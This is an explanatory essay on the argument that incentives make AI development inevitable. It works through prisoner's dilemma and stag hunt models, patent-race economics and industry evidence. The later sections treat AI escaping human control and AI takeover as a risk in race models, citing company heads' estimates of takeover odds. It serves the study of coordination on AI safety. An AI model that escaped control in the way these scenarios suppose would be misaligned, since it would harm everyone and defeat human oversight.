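# Incentives, competition and the predictability of AI development

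## The argument from incentives and the terms it uses

A few developers build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most are companies, and some may eventually be state programmes. Several openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the economically or militarily important mental work that people do. Some of these companies' leaders and staff also warn that such systems could escape human control. An outsider may ask why they do not stop, or at least slow down.

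People often argue that AI will be developed whatever anyone prefers, and that its direction is predictable, because money, rivalry and the fear of falling behind leave each developer no reason to hold back. This is the argument from incentives. An incentive is anything that makes an action rewarding for the person who takes it, including money, security, status and belief in a mission. The conclusion resembles technological determinism, the older view that technology follows a course that human choices can hardly change. But in the argument from incentives, people do choose, and they make similar choices because they face the same pressures.

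### The argument in six steps

Its defenders seldom write the argument out in full. Set out step by step, it runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI promises its developer very large gains.
2. Developers act on those gains.
3. Where there are rivals, unilateral restraint (slowing down or stopping without any assurance that the rivals will) costs the developer who tries it and changes little.
4. Rivals cannot bind one another to hold back together.
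5. So development continues, whatever individuals prefer.
6. What continues regardless can be forecast.

The third step combines two claims, that a developer would lose a lot by slowing down and that its doing so would not slow the field. Either claim can be true without the other. A developer with a long lead might lose little by slowing down, and a developer whose discoveries everyone else copies might slow the whole field. The argument works only if both claims are true of every developer that matters.

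The sixth step does not follow from the fifth. People will almost certainly go on trading shares, but nobody can work out next year's prices from that. How well incentives support a forecast also depends on what is being forecast. Someone who calls AI predictable may mean its direction (which abilities developers will pursue, and roughly in what order), its pace (how much ability improves per year), the date by which it reaches some milestone, or the form of the result (whether AI replaces workers or assists them, who controls it, how safe it is). Incentives bear most clearly on direction, because they are facts about what people want. A date also depends on how hard the remaining technical problems are, which developers' wishes do not determine.

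### Joining in and winning

People who accept most of these steps draw quite different advice from them. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue for joining in the automation of work. They write for Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate jobs entirely, and their essay ends with a recruitment notice. The essay compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it from reaching the valley floor. The authors infer from simultaneous inventions and failed bans that people will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and form, whatever anyone decides now. They also argue that AI that replaces workers will win out over AI that assists them, because needing a person present limits how much work gets done, and they conclude that a company can only hasten the change or wait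 for others to bring it about.

That forecast covers direction and form but not timing, since barriers can delay the outcome. Inevitability alone is also no reason to hurry, so Barnett and colleagues have to argue separately that full automation is desirable, chiefly because they expect it to bring abundance and medical cures. A reader could accept their whole argument about incentives, dispute the benefits, and conclude that delay is worthwhile.

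Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The free world must prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, contains the best-known statement of the race argument between states. He expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than the most capable people, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then decide a war as thoroughly as better technology decided the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition won the ground campaign of that war in 100 hours, and its total losses were 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. If progress is fast enough, he thinks, a lead of months might be enough. He expects China to compete seriously once its leaders understand this, by building more power plants and data centres than the United States and by stealing the algorithms.

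Aschenbrenner's case against treaties depends on the size of this prize. Governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see the danger of finishing a few months behind, so each would be tempted to break an agreement with a secret crash programme. He argues that an AI treaty would be as fragile as nuclear disarmament to near zero, where a small secret programme could overturn the balance. The arms cuts of the 1980s didn't carry this risk because the superpowers kept thousands of warheads each, and a few more would not have given either side a decisive advantage. In his version, then, the fourth step of the argument, that rivals cannot bind one another, depends on the first, that the gains are very large. If the gains turn out smaller, or arrive gradually enough for others to catch up, this reason for giving up on treaties weakens. He grants that nobody knows the limits of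 science or the frictions that could slow progress, but he thinks a decisive advantage would not require anything miraculous.

He thinks restraint is possible for a country with a long enough lead. A country two years ahead could use part of its lead for pacing, which means deliberately developing more slowly than it could so that safety work can keep up. He mentions a six-month delay at a critical moment, which would be too long for a country only two months ahead. So he wants the United States to race now (to develop as fast as it can because rivals do, or might) in order to have time to slow down later, and to offer China a settlement once it is clear who will win. He tentatively dates AGI to "~2027?", but that date does not follow from the argument about rivalry.

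### Alexander's lake

The argument can also support a call for outside rules. Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) did the most to spread this version among people who worry about AI. Alexander borrows the name Moloch from a demon in an Allen Ginsberg poem and uses it for whatever sustains a system that everyone inside it hates. He collects cases in which each person acts sensibly and all of them end up worse off. Zvi Mowshowitz counts fourteen such cases in *Moloch Hasn't Won*.

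Alexander imagines a lake with a thousand fish farms, each owned by a different company and each earning $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so if all thousand pollute, none earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone installs one, each farm earns $700. Then one owner switches his filter off. He earns $999 and the rest earn $699, so others copy him. By the time four hundred have done so, he earns $600, less than when everyone filtered, and the owners who still filter earn $300. A voluntary pact restores the filters until one owner ignores it. The remedy is obvious from what Alexander calls a "god's-eye-view", but no owner can bring it about alone. He calls the story the core of his objection to libertarianism.

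Two farms are enough to show how the incentives work, provided that each does more damage. Suppose that Steve and Mike are the only owners and that every unfiltered farm costs each of them $200 a month. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, Steve and Mike are called players. A payoff is the value a player puts on an outcome, written as a number. The payoffs in the table are monthly earnings in dollars, with Steve's listed first.

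| | Mike filters | Mike does not filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Steve filters** | 700, 700 | 500, 800 |
| **Steve does not filter** | 800, 500 | 600, 600 |

A best reply is the choice that pays a player most, given what the other does. If Mike filters, Steve earns $800 by polluting and $700 by filtering. If Mike pollutes, Steve earns $600 by polluting and $500 by filtering. Polluting is his best reply in both cases, so it is his dominant strategy, the choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. Mike's position is the same, so both pollute and earn $600 each. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only his own. Yet both would prefer the $700 each would earn if they both filtered. A prisoner's dilemma is a situation like this one, in which each side's dominant strategy leads to a result that both like less than mutual restraint.

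The cause is an externality, a cost or benefit to others that the actor does not take into account. When Steve switches off his filter, he saves $300 and does $400 of damage, but half of that damage falls on Mike.

The lake is a prisoner's dilemma only if the damage that one unfiltered farm does to each owner, *d*, is between $150 and $300. Steve gains by switching off his filter as long as *d* is below $300, the price of the filter. If both owners pollute, each loses 2*d*, which is worse than paying for a filter only if *d* is above $150. At $100, both owners earn $800 with dirty water and $700 with clean, so neither would gain from an agreement to filter, a case known as deadlock. Above $300, each owner saves money by filtering, whatever the other does.

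A change in the market can alter the game too. If *d* is $200 again and a buyer pays each farm an extra $200 a month when the whole lake is clean, each farm earns $900 when both filter, while a lone polluter still gets $800. Steve now does best by doing whatever Mike does. Filtering together and polluting together are both Nash equilibria, which makes the game a stag hunt, and which one the owners reach depends on whether each trusts the other. They could both filter without a policeman if each had good evidence of what the other was doing.

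Alexander's critics have mostly attacked his assumptions about people. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a post on the blog Nintil, objects that most social dilemmas are repeated, so players can reward and punish one another, and that nobody is wholly selfish. This is a fair reply about neighbours on a lake, but it is weaker against Aschenbrenner. He expects the winner of the AI race to settle matters for good, which would leave no later rounds in which to reward or punish anyone.

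### Which game, and who is playing

News reports on AI tend to treat the choice of game as settled. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". It was prompted by "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by 1,224 employees of AI companies, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers accept that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They treat rivals' inability to bind one another as a solvable problem, and ask the American government to support work on the tools needed to solve it. They also write that it is "hard to predict" how far automated research will speed up progress. They evidently hold the third step of the argument with conviction while rejecting the sixth.

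Others say the pressures are not what they seem. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay of August 2026, argues that a high enough chance of losing control of the AI turns the game into a stag hunt. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has disputed the whole picture for years. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) argues that economic forces are weaker than people suppose, and that people have a bad habit of treating a temporary delay as no delay at all. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) she distinguishes what people do from what is in their interest. For example, cities may compete to haul wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Similarly, a company that races shows that its leaders believe racing is in their interest, but they may be mistaken.

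The players also have different incentives. Companies compete for customers, staff and capital. States care about security and power as well as growth. Investors want a return, and a great many people are now investors. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on the AI story and that a third of American wealth is in the same shares. Chip makers sell to several rivals at once, so they can profit whoever wins the race. Governments can influence developers through chip makers, as the United States does with its export controls. Researchers have careers, reputations and consciences to consider. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, one of the signers Mowshowitz quotes, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wishes they were harder. Each group's payoffs can differ from the public's. Grace observed in Time in 2023 that most people have little at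 stake in whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a great deal.

So a race between companies and a race between states may be different games. A company that comes second may still have a good business, or it can merge with the winner. Nintil gives the example of PayPal, whose staff worked 100-hour weeks to beat Elon Musk's X.com until the two firms merged on equal terms in 2000. A state that comes second in Aschenbrenner's race loses its security, and it cannot merge with its rival. Companies in one country also have a government that can impose the same rule on all of them. The fish farmers had no such authority over them, and neither do the United States and China. The two races still affect each other. An American law could relieve OpenAI and Anthropic of the fear that the other will pull ahead, but lawmakers might refuse to pass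 it for fear of China.

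## What developers gain by being first

The argument from incentives starts from the claims that advanced AI promises its developer very large gains and that developers pursue those gains. A race also depends on the gap between what the first to finish earns and what the others earn, because a developer that expected to earn the same whether it finished first or third would have little reason to hurry. Economists have modelled that gap since the 1970s, usually with patents in mind.

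### The economics of a research race

In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) modeled a race in which a firm's research spending determines its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it succeeds, given that it has not succeeded yet. At a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, a firm waits ten years for success on average. The first firm to succeed takes the prize and the others get nothing. The hazard rates of independent firms add up, so with two such firms, the first success comes after five years on average.

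Suppose that the prize is worth *V* on the day a firm wins it, and that firms discount future money at a rate *r* per year. A firm with hazard rate *h* then expects

*hV* / (*r* + the sum of all firms' hazard rates) − cost.

Rivals' effort appears only in the denominator. The harder rivals work, the sooner one of them is likely to win, and the less a firm's own chance of winning is worth.

In a simple example, two firms compete for a prize of 100, with a discount rate of 0.05. Each can work slowly, with a hazard rate of 0.1 and no cost, or fast, with a hazard rate of 0.2 and an upfront cost of 10. If both work slowly, each has an expected payoff of 0.1 × 100 / (0.05 + 0.2) = 40. If one speeds up while the other stays slow, the faster firm's expected payoff is 0.2 × 100 / (0.05 + 0.3) − 10 ≈ 47.1.

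| | Firm 2 slow | Firm 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 slow** | 40, 40 | 28.6, 47.1 |
| **Firm 1 fast** | 47.1, 28.6 | 34.4, 34.4 |

Each firm does better by going fast whether its rival is slow or fast, so both go fast, and each ends up 5.6 worse off than if both had stayed slow. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like Steve and Mike's on the lake. Customers may well welcome the race, since it cuts the average wait for the invention from five years to two and a half. Loury's complaint was that such races are wasteful, because firms spend more on research than is best for society even if the prize equals the invention's full value to society. In some versions of his model, too many firms also join in.

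With these speeds and costs, the firms face a dilemma only if the prize is between 63 and 225. Below 63, going fast is not dominant. Above 225, the game becomes deadlock: the invention is so valuable that both firms gain from having it sooner, even after paying to hurry, and neither would want an agreement to slow down. The enormous value of AI, which people often cite as the reason its developers are trapped, could equally mean that they are content to race and that any harm falls on others.

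A firm with no rival would also hurry in this example, since it expects 70 by going fast and 66.7 by going slowly. Part of any developer's haste comes from wanting income sooner, and would remain without competitors.

Whether rivalry makes a firm try harder depends partly on how the firm pays for research. In Loury's model, firms pay once, upfront, and each spends less as more of them compete, although the first success still comes sooner. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) instead assume that firms pay continuously until one succeeds, so the losers stop paying when a rival wins. They find that each firm then spends more as more of them compete. The table below gives the most that a firm in the example would pay to go fast.

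| | One payment at the start | Payment per year until someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **No rival** | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| **Slow rival** | 17.1 | 6.0 |
| **Fast rival** | 15.9 | 7.1 |

If the firm pays yearly, it will pay more the faster its rival is. If it makes a single payment, the amount rises with the rival's speed at first and then falls, because a very fast rival makes a large outlay more likely to be wasted. AI developers pay in both ways, since they commit much of the cost of a data centre in advance but pay for salaries and electricity regularly.

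### When hurrying stops paying

Winners seldom take the whole prize, because rivals can usually copy some of what they see. If the total prize stays at 100 but the loser collects 40 of it by imitation as soon as the winner succeeds, two slow firms each still expect 40. A firm that speeds up alone now expects only 35.7, and a firm facing a fast rival does better to stay slow and copy (40, compared with 34.4). Neither firm has a reason to hurry, even though the invention is worth as much as before. In this example, going fast is a dominant strategy only if the winner takes more than 79 of the 100, and going slowly is dominant if the winner takes less than 75.

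In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) apply the same reasoning to two countries. The country that reaches AGI first receives *A*, and the other adopts the technology later and receives *B*. A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *x* is the slower country's chance of finishing first. If accelerating doubles its speed, *x* is one third and the gain is a sixth of the difference between *A* and *B*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if this gain is larger than the shared harm from reckless development. They list a second-mover advantage, where the slower country benefits from the leader's work, among the possibilities their model leaves out. If *B* were larger than *A*, each country would prefer the other to go first.

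The early race models are also odd in that no firm can be ahead. A firm that has worked for nine years is no closer to success than one that has just started. Doraszelski (2003) explains that what a firm has learned from past research is irrelevant to its current effort, because the models use memoryless waiting times.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race in which experience matters. In the basic model, the longer a firm has spent on research, the higher its chance of making the discovery at any moment, if it hasn't already done so. The project is profitable for one firm but not for two that both continue to the end. Even a tiny head start then decides the race. The leader will always be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. It will not quit after that, so the follower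 would be working at a loss. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower gives up at the start. To stay in the race, it would need some prospect of becoming the favourite, even if its chance of winning were already nearly equal to the leader's.

A follower may leapfrog the leader by stumbling on a preliminary discovery, or it may catch up before the leader notices if news of rivals' work arrives late. When this is possible, firms that are nearly level compete hard, and laggards drop out once the gap is wide. According to the literature survey in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), Harris and Vickers also studied how laggards become discouraged, in models from 1985 and 1987.

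All of this assumes that the prize is too small to justify two competitors racing to the end. Fudenberg and colleagues note that if it is large enough, research is a dominant strategy and no head start will drive the follower out. A developer that is clearly behind in AI may therefore have good reason to continue if it thinks the market (or the military value) is large enough for more than one.

Aghion, Bloom, Blundell and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found that innovation among British companies, measured by patents, rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an inverted U. They explain that stronger competition makes pulling ahead more valuable when firms are level, but when one firm has a long lead, it reduces what a laggard could earn by catching up, so the laggard tries less. An extra competitor in AI could therefore speed up development when developers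 are close, but have little effect or even slow it when one is far ahead.

### Drugs and disk drives

*Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) tests whether drug companies race each other for patents, as in the textbook example of two firms chasing the same molecule. Five American and five European companies, which together did about a quarter of the world's drug research, supplied confidential records covering more than 17 years. The records gave spending on narrowly defined programmes, such as a single class of blood-pressure drug, so Cockburn and Henderson could compare firms working on the same problem.

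Cockburn later described the test in a chapter of *Risk and Return* (1999), published by Britain's Office of Health Economics. He compared the racing theory to the Klondike gold rush. Under that theory, news of a discovery should bring everyone running, and each nugget a rival digs up should leave fewer for the rest. He used each year's 100 most cited life-science papers as a sign of such news.

A firm's spending on a programme depended almost entirely on what it had spent the year before, and rivals' spending had no detectable effect after controlling for scientific news. Rivals' successes did not use up the firm's opportunities. A firm whose competitors were 10% more productive than average, measured in important patents per research dollar, was about 2% more productive itself, presumably because it learned from them.

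This is good evidence against the crude model, but it covers only drug discovery, not clinical trials, where firms may behave differently. Firms that had already fallen behind and given up would also weaken any link between rivals' budgets. Cockburn and Henderson accept that strategy may still drive investment, and claim only that the extreme winner-takes-all models describe the drug industry badly. Cockburn's explanation is that drug research offers many prizes, because patients respond differently to similar drugs and a late drug can still be useful and profitable.

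Disk drives offered fewer such niches. The firm with the densest drive could take customers from everyone else, at least until the next generation. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that firms trailing the leader innovated more, even after allowing for technological opportunity, shortage of finance and firms' entry and exit. The pattern was weaker where there were many entrants or where firms made drives for their own use. *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility* (Franco and Filson, 2000) summarises Lerner's evidence as showing that laggards close behind the leaders tended to catch up, while those further behind were more likely to leave the industry. This is roughly consistent with Fudenberg and colleagues' model of leapfrogging.

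The usual explanation for why a trailing firm would try harder than the leader is that it has more to gain. A contributor to an online discussion, *Is AI like disk drives*, argues that a better drive mostly lets the leader keep customers it already has, while a challenger takes them from others. If the best drive on the market earns 80, a leader already earning 60 gains 20 by inventing it, and a challenger earning 10 gains 70.

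The same logic can hold back a firm that otherwise has strong reasons to move first. Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, fitted a model to disk-drive makers between 1981 and 1998. Established firms had lower costs of innovating than newcomers and strong reasons to innovate before them, but they were still slower. Their reluctance to undercut their own products explains at least 51% of the difference in timing. The claim that developers act on the gains before them should therefore count only gains over what they already earn. A company that earns its money from advertisements beside web searches has less to gain than a start-up from a chatbot that replaces searching, though this may change once a start-up offers one.

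Racing does occur in other industries. Thompson and Kuhn (2017) developed a general method for identifying patent races and found that they are common, particularly in information technology. Machokoto et al. found that innovation at 4,545 American firms between 1968 and 2018 responded to innovation by their peers, and more so where competition was stronger. But they also found that firms tend to follow others that seem better informed. Two companies that raise their budgets together may be racing, or one may have concluded from the other's confidence that the technology works. An observer cannot tell from spending alone which of these explains an AI developer's decision to match a rival's data centres.

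### How long a lead in AI is worth having

General-purpose AI models seem closer to disk drives than to drugs, because many customers can compare them on the same tasks and move to a better one. If so, the gain from being first is the extra income a developer earns while it stays ahead. Estimates of AI's total value are a poor guide to that gain. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates from 2023 of up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide, but these cover the whole economy, and the first developer might never collect most of that value.

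A lead that earns 5 a year forever is worth 100 at the discount rate used above. It is worth 13.9 if it lasts three years, 4.9 if it lasts one year and 2.5 if it lasts six months. In the worked example, going fast is a dominant strategy only if the prize exceeds 63, so a lead earning 5 a year would have to last about twenty years. A one-year lead would have to earn 65 in that year.

Several things shorten leads in AI. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, limit what the leader can charge customers who do not need the best model. Staff also take know-how to other firms when they leave. Franco and Filson report that former employees of existing firms started about 40 disk-drive companies over twenty years, a quarter of all entrants. Former employees of one firm, Shugart, started seven of these, including the four largest American suppliers to computer makers. Similarly,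 a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic.

Drug companies kept investing in research even as the first drug in a class lost its lead sooner. In the OHE volume, Adrian Towse and Trevor Leighton traced 100 drugs in 19 classes sold in Britain. In the 1960s the first drug in a class had the market to itself for an average of 6.5 years. By the 1990s that had fallen to two years, and a third drug followed 1.2 years after the second. Followers had also mostly stopped charging more than the first drug, with 26 of the 37 launched from 1990 to 1998 costing the same or less. Yet George Yarrow, commenting in the same volume, saw some evidence that companies' research was growing relative to their size.

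Developers can have good reason to spend heavily even when leads are short, because the spending also keeps them from dropping out. Suppose a developer earns 5 a year as long as it stays within reach of the best models. If it slips six months behind, earns nothing in that time and then recovers its place, it loses 2.5. If it leaves for good, it loses 100. This developer has a powerful reason to keep going but only a modest one to be first. The fear of falling behind would then explain why no developer stops, but not why none slows down for a few months.

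This reasoning is weakest in assuming that a developer that falls behind can recover. Thompson and Kuhn found that the winners of patent races go on to do more follow-on innovation, so a small lead may grow. Customers may not return, and researchers may prefer to work for the leader. If AI systems take over much of the research on their successors, a developer that is slightly ahead could extend its lead in a way that disk-drive makers never could.

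That possibility reverses the effect of a short lead. Aschenbrenner expects a final prize, a point after which no one can catch the leader. If he is right, every month is valuable in a close race. But a month's delay would matter little in a close race if developers expect next year's competition to resemble this year's. So we can't infer the strength of the incentive from the length of the lead. It depends on whether developers think leads will stay temporary, and they may be wrong either way.

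Fudenberg and Koh model AI development as a race with no finish line. Each developer's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but its own capability matters more, so both earn more when they advance together. Without the risk of disaster, which is their paper's main subject, both developers would prefer that both race.

### Motives other than profit

States seek military advantage, which is harder to share than a market. Individuals may simply want to win. Abraham and colleagues mention that Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google who already had more money than he could spend, pushed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Such motives fit easily into the models, because a founder who cares about being first for its own sake places a higher value on the first prize but not on the second.

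Concern for the public can lead a developer to hurry or to stay slow, depending on what it thinks of its rivals. Suppose a developer in the worked example regards a rival's victory as a calamity, worth −50 to it instead of 0. Against a slow rival, going fast would be worth up to 22.9 to this developer, compared with 17.1 to one interested only in profit. A developer that valued success at 100 whoever achieved it would stay slow, because its only reason to hurry would be to bring the benefits forward, which in the example is worth less than 10.

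OpenAI and Anthropic illustrate both attitudes. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. In the model's terms, OpenAI would value a trustworthy rival's win nearly as much as its own. The promise takes effect only if OpenAI is willing to call a rival trustworthy. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety, and the company they started became another strong competitor. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of several rival companies said they agreed.

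## Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt: which game developers are in

The heads of AI companies who agreed in September 2026 that the industry should slow down could all be sincere and still race. Each company would be tempted to break an agreement to slow down if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, but not if they were in a stag hunt and trusted one another. Which game developers are in depends largely on how likely they think a disaster is and how bad they think it would be compared with the value of winning.

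### Adding disaster to an arms race

Grace worked through simple versions of the question in 2022. In her model of a classic arms race, building weapons costs 1, and a side that ends up with more weapons takes everything the other side owns, worth 10. Building is the dominant strategy, so both sides build, neither gets ahead, and each is 1 worse off. In Time the following year, she wrote that AI is different because the winner may be the AI itself. She compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully, but one of them thinks that someone else might sprint, and that he could sprint more carefully himself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly distinguishes the familiar dangers of an arms race, losing it or provoking a nuclear war, from the danger that AI escapes control and everyone loses.

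Grace includes this danger by supposing that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both sides lose everything. A side that builds alone loses 1 by building and then has an equal chance of gaining or losing 10, so its expected payoff is −1. The table shows one side's expected payoffs, and the other side's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
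| **Hold back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Build** | −1 | −6 |

Each side now does best by copying the other, which makes this a stag hunt. With Grace's other numbers unchanged, building is dominant if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and holding back is dominant if it is above 90%. She made the numbers up to illustrate the point. The danger has to be so high before restraint becomes stable partly because, in her model, a side that holds back loses 10 whether its rival conquers it or both sides are destroyed.

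*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay, models a race between two sides in which losing control of the AI can be much worse than losing the race. Winning with an AI that stays under control is worth *W*, and losing to such an AI is worth −*W*. The winner loses control with probability *q*, in which case both sides get *D*, a large negative number. If neither side builds, both get 0. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so *W* and −*W* cancel out and each side's expected payoff is *qD*.

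| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −(1 − *q*)*W* + *qD* |
| **Build** | (1 − *q*)*W* + *qD* | *qD* |

If the rival builds, building as well is better by (1 − *q*)*W*. The danger exists anyway, and joining in replaces certain defeat with an even chance of victory. If the rival holds back, building pays only if the expected gain, (1 − *q*)*W*, is larger than the expected harm, *q*|*D*|, where |*D*| is the size of the loss without its minus sign. The two are equal when

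*q\** = *W* / (*W* + |*D*|).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the danger is below *q\** and a stag hunt when it is above. If *W* is 10 and *D* is −90, *q\** is 10%. The next table gives a side's payoffs when the danger is below 10% and when it is above.

| | *q* = 5% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **Build alone** | 5 | −10 |
| **Both hold back** | 0 | 0 |
| **Both build** | −4.5 | −18 |
| **Hold back alone** | −14 | −26 |

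At 5%, a side gains 5 by building while its rival holds back, so both sides would have an incentive to break an agreement to hold back. At 20%, a side that broke the agreement would expect to lose 10.

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that deterrence can't work for AI as it does for nuclear weapons unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". He reasoned that a country that holds back can't retaliate by building its own AI once its rival's is running. But *q\** is as high as 50% only if losing control is no worse than losing the race. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, *q\** is 10%, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, *q\** is 1%. The essay treats nine times as a conservative assumption, since losing control probably means extinction.

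*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also compares the AI race to a nuclear standoff, which is also a stag hunt. A country that strikes first loses 2 to its enemy's surviving missiles, two that strike each other lose 4 each, and one that is struck without striking loses 5. In the AI race, the harm from going first comes from the AI itself, so deterrence doesn't need a rival that can hit back.

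### How much trust restraint requires

In a stag hunt, a pause is stable once both sides expect it, but they may not. At a danger of 20%, a side whose rival builds gets −26 by holding back and −18 by building, so holding back leaves it 8 worse off. If the rival holds back, the side gets 0 by doing the same and −10 by building, so holding back leaves it 10 better off. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back has the higher expected payoff when 10*p* exceeds 8(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be above 8/18, or about 44%.

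A side should hold back only if *p* is at least (1 − *q*)*W* / *q*|*D*|, the expected gain from winning divided by the expected harm of losing control. At *q\** the two are equal, so the side would have to be certain that its rival will hold back. With *W* at 10 and *D* at −90, it needs to be 82% confident when the danger is 12%, 63% when it is 15%, and 26% when it is 30%. The change from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt therefore makes little practical difference when the danger is only just above *q\**.

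The essay cites company heads' statements about the danger as evidence that, by their own estimates, cooperation should be possible. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind accept that it is above zero. This is weaker support than it seems, because the answer depends as much on how bad losing control is relative to how good winning is as on the probability, and nobody can measure that ratio. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, someone who puts the danger at 10% is exactly at *q\**, where only certainty that the rival will hold back would justify restraint. If it is ninety-nine times as bad, the same person needs only 9% confidence that the rival will hold back.

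Ash's fear of losing also matters, because the worse defeat would be, the more a side loses by trusting a rival that races. The severity of defeat doesn't affect *q\**, since a side whose rival holds back has no one to lose to. Suppose that defeat means a loss of 50 instead of 10, with the danger still at 20%. Trusting a rival that races then leaves a side 24 worse off, and the confidence it needs that its rival will hold back rises from 44% to 71%. The game is still a stag hunt, but two wary rivals could easily end up racing.

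### The RAND model

Abraham and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, present a model that contains both games, although their report's title includes the words "A Prisoner's Dilemma". Two countries each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them is certain to develop AGI. As before, the winner receives *A* and the other country *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the dangers of haste, including misuse, conflict between great powers and loss of control.

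Suppose *A* is 100 and *B* is 40, and a country that accelerates alone has a two-in-three chance of finishing first. Raising its chance from one in two to two in three is worth 10.

| | *c* = 5 | *c* = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| **Accelerate alone** | 75 | 65 |
| **Both keep to the baseline** | 70 | 70 |
| **Both accelerate** | 65 | 55 |
| **Keep to the baseline alone** | 55 | 45 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the shared harm, *c*, is less than 10, the gain from getting ahead. When *c* is more than 10, it is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. As in the essay, a country should keep to the baseline only if its confidence that the other will do the same is at least the gain divided by the harm. When *c* is 15, that threshold is 10/15, or 67%.

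So the two works almost entirely agree on the theory but disagree about how large the danger seems to decision-makers. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate *c*. They expect incentives to favour acceleration until countries share an understanding of the risks and have ways to coordinate, whereas the essay says many decision-makers already see enough danger.

Restraint also means different things in the models. In the essay, if both sides hold back, there is no superintelligent AI and no danger. In the RAND model, AGI arrives anyway, and restraint removes only the extra danger that comes from haste. The same person could therefore regard a proposed ban as a stag hunt and a proposed speed limit as a prisoner's dilemma. In the essay's numbers, winning is worth 10, losing −10 and loss of control −90. Raising the chance of finishing first from one-half to two-thirds is then worth about 3.3. If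 haste adds three percentage points to the chance of losing control, it lowers the expected payoff by only 2.7, so the choice of speed is a prisoner's dilemma even for someone who puts the total danger at 20%. Haste would have to add about 3.7 points to make it a stag hunt. Developers who propose to slow down without stopping are closer to this game than to the essay's.

Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated version, in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does so once, a strategy called a grim trigger. Suppose *c* is 5, which makes a single round a prisoner's dilemma, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. A country that cheats has a 10% chance of gaining its advantage of 10 before the other responds, which is an expected gain of 1. Cheating also leads to a loss of 5 that both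 could have avoided by holding back until the end. Because this loss is larger than the gain, the threat is enough to keep both at the baseline.

This result leaves out what countries earn from AI before AGI arrives. With a 10% chance of AGI per round, they can expect nine rounds of that income. If going slowly together lowers each country's income by more than about 0.44 a round, restraint fails, even if a cheater earns no more than it would if both accelerated. The threat also weakens as AGI comes closer. At a 60% chance per round, a country gains 6 by cheating, more than the 5 it loses. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance fixed, and acceleration in their model affects who gets AGI but not how soon. They list a chance that changes over time as a possible extension.

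A round in this model is in effect the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond to it. Better monitoring shortens the rounds, so a country that cheats is less likely to reach AGI before the other reacts. This partly answers the objection that the AI race has no later rounds in which to punish cheating, because there can be many rounds before AGI arrives, even if there are none afterward.

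### Rivals who see different games

In both models, the two sides have the same beliefs. If one side instead puts the danger at 5% and its rival puts it at 20%, with the essay's payoffs, the optimistic side builds whatever its rival does. The pessimistic side would prefer that neither side build, but because it expects the other to build, it builds too, for a payoff of −18 rather than the −26 it would get by holding back. A pause is possible only if both sides see enough danger, so worried company heads in the West are not enough if either the Chinese or the American government is unworried.

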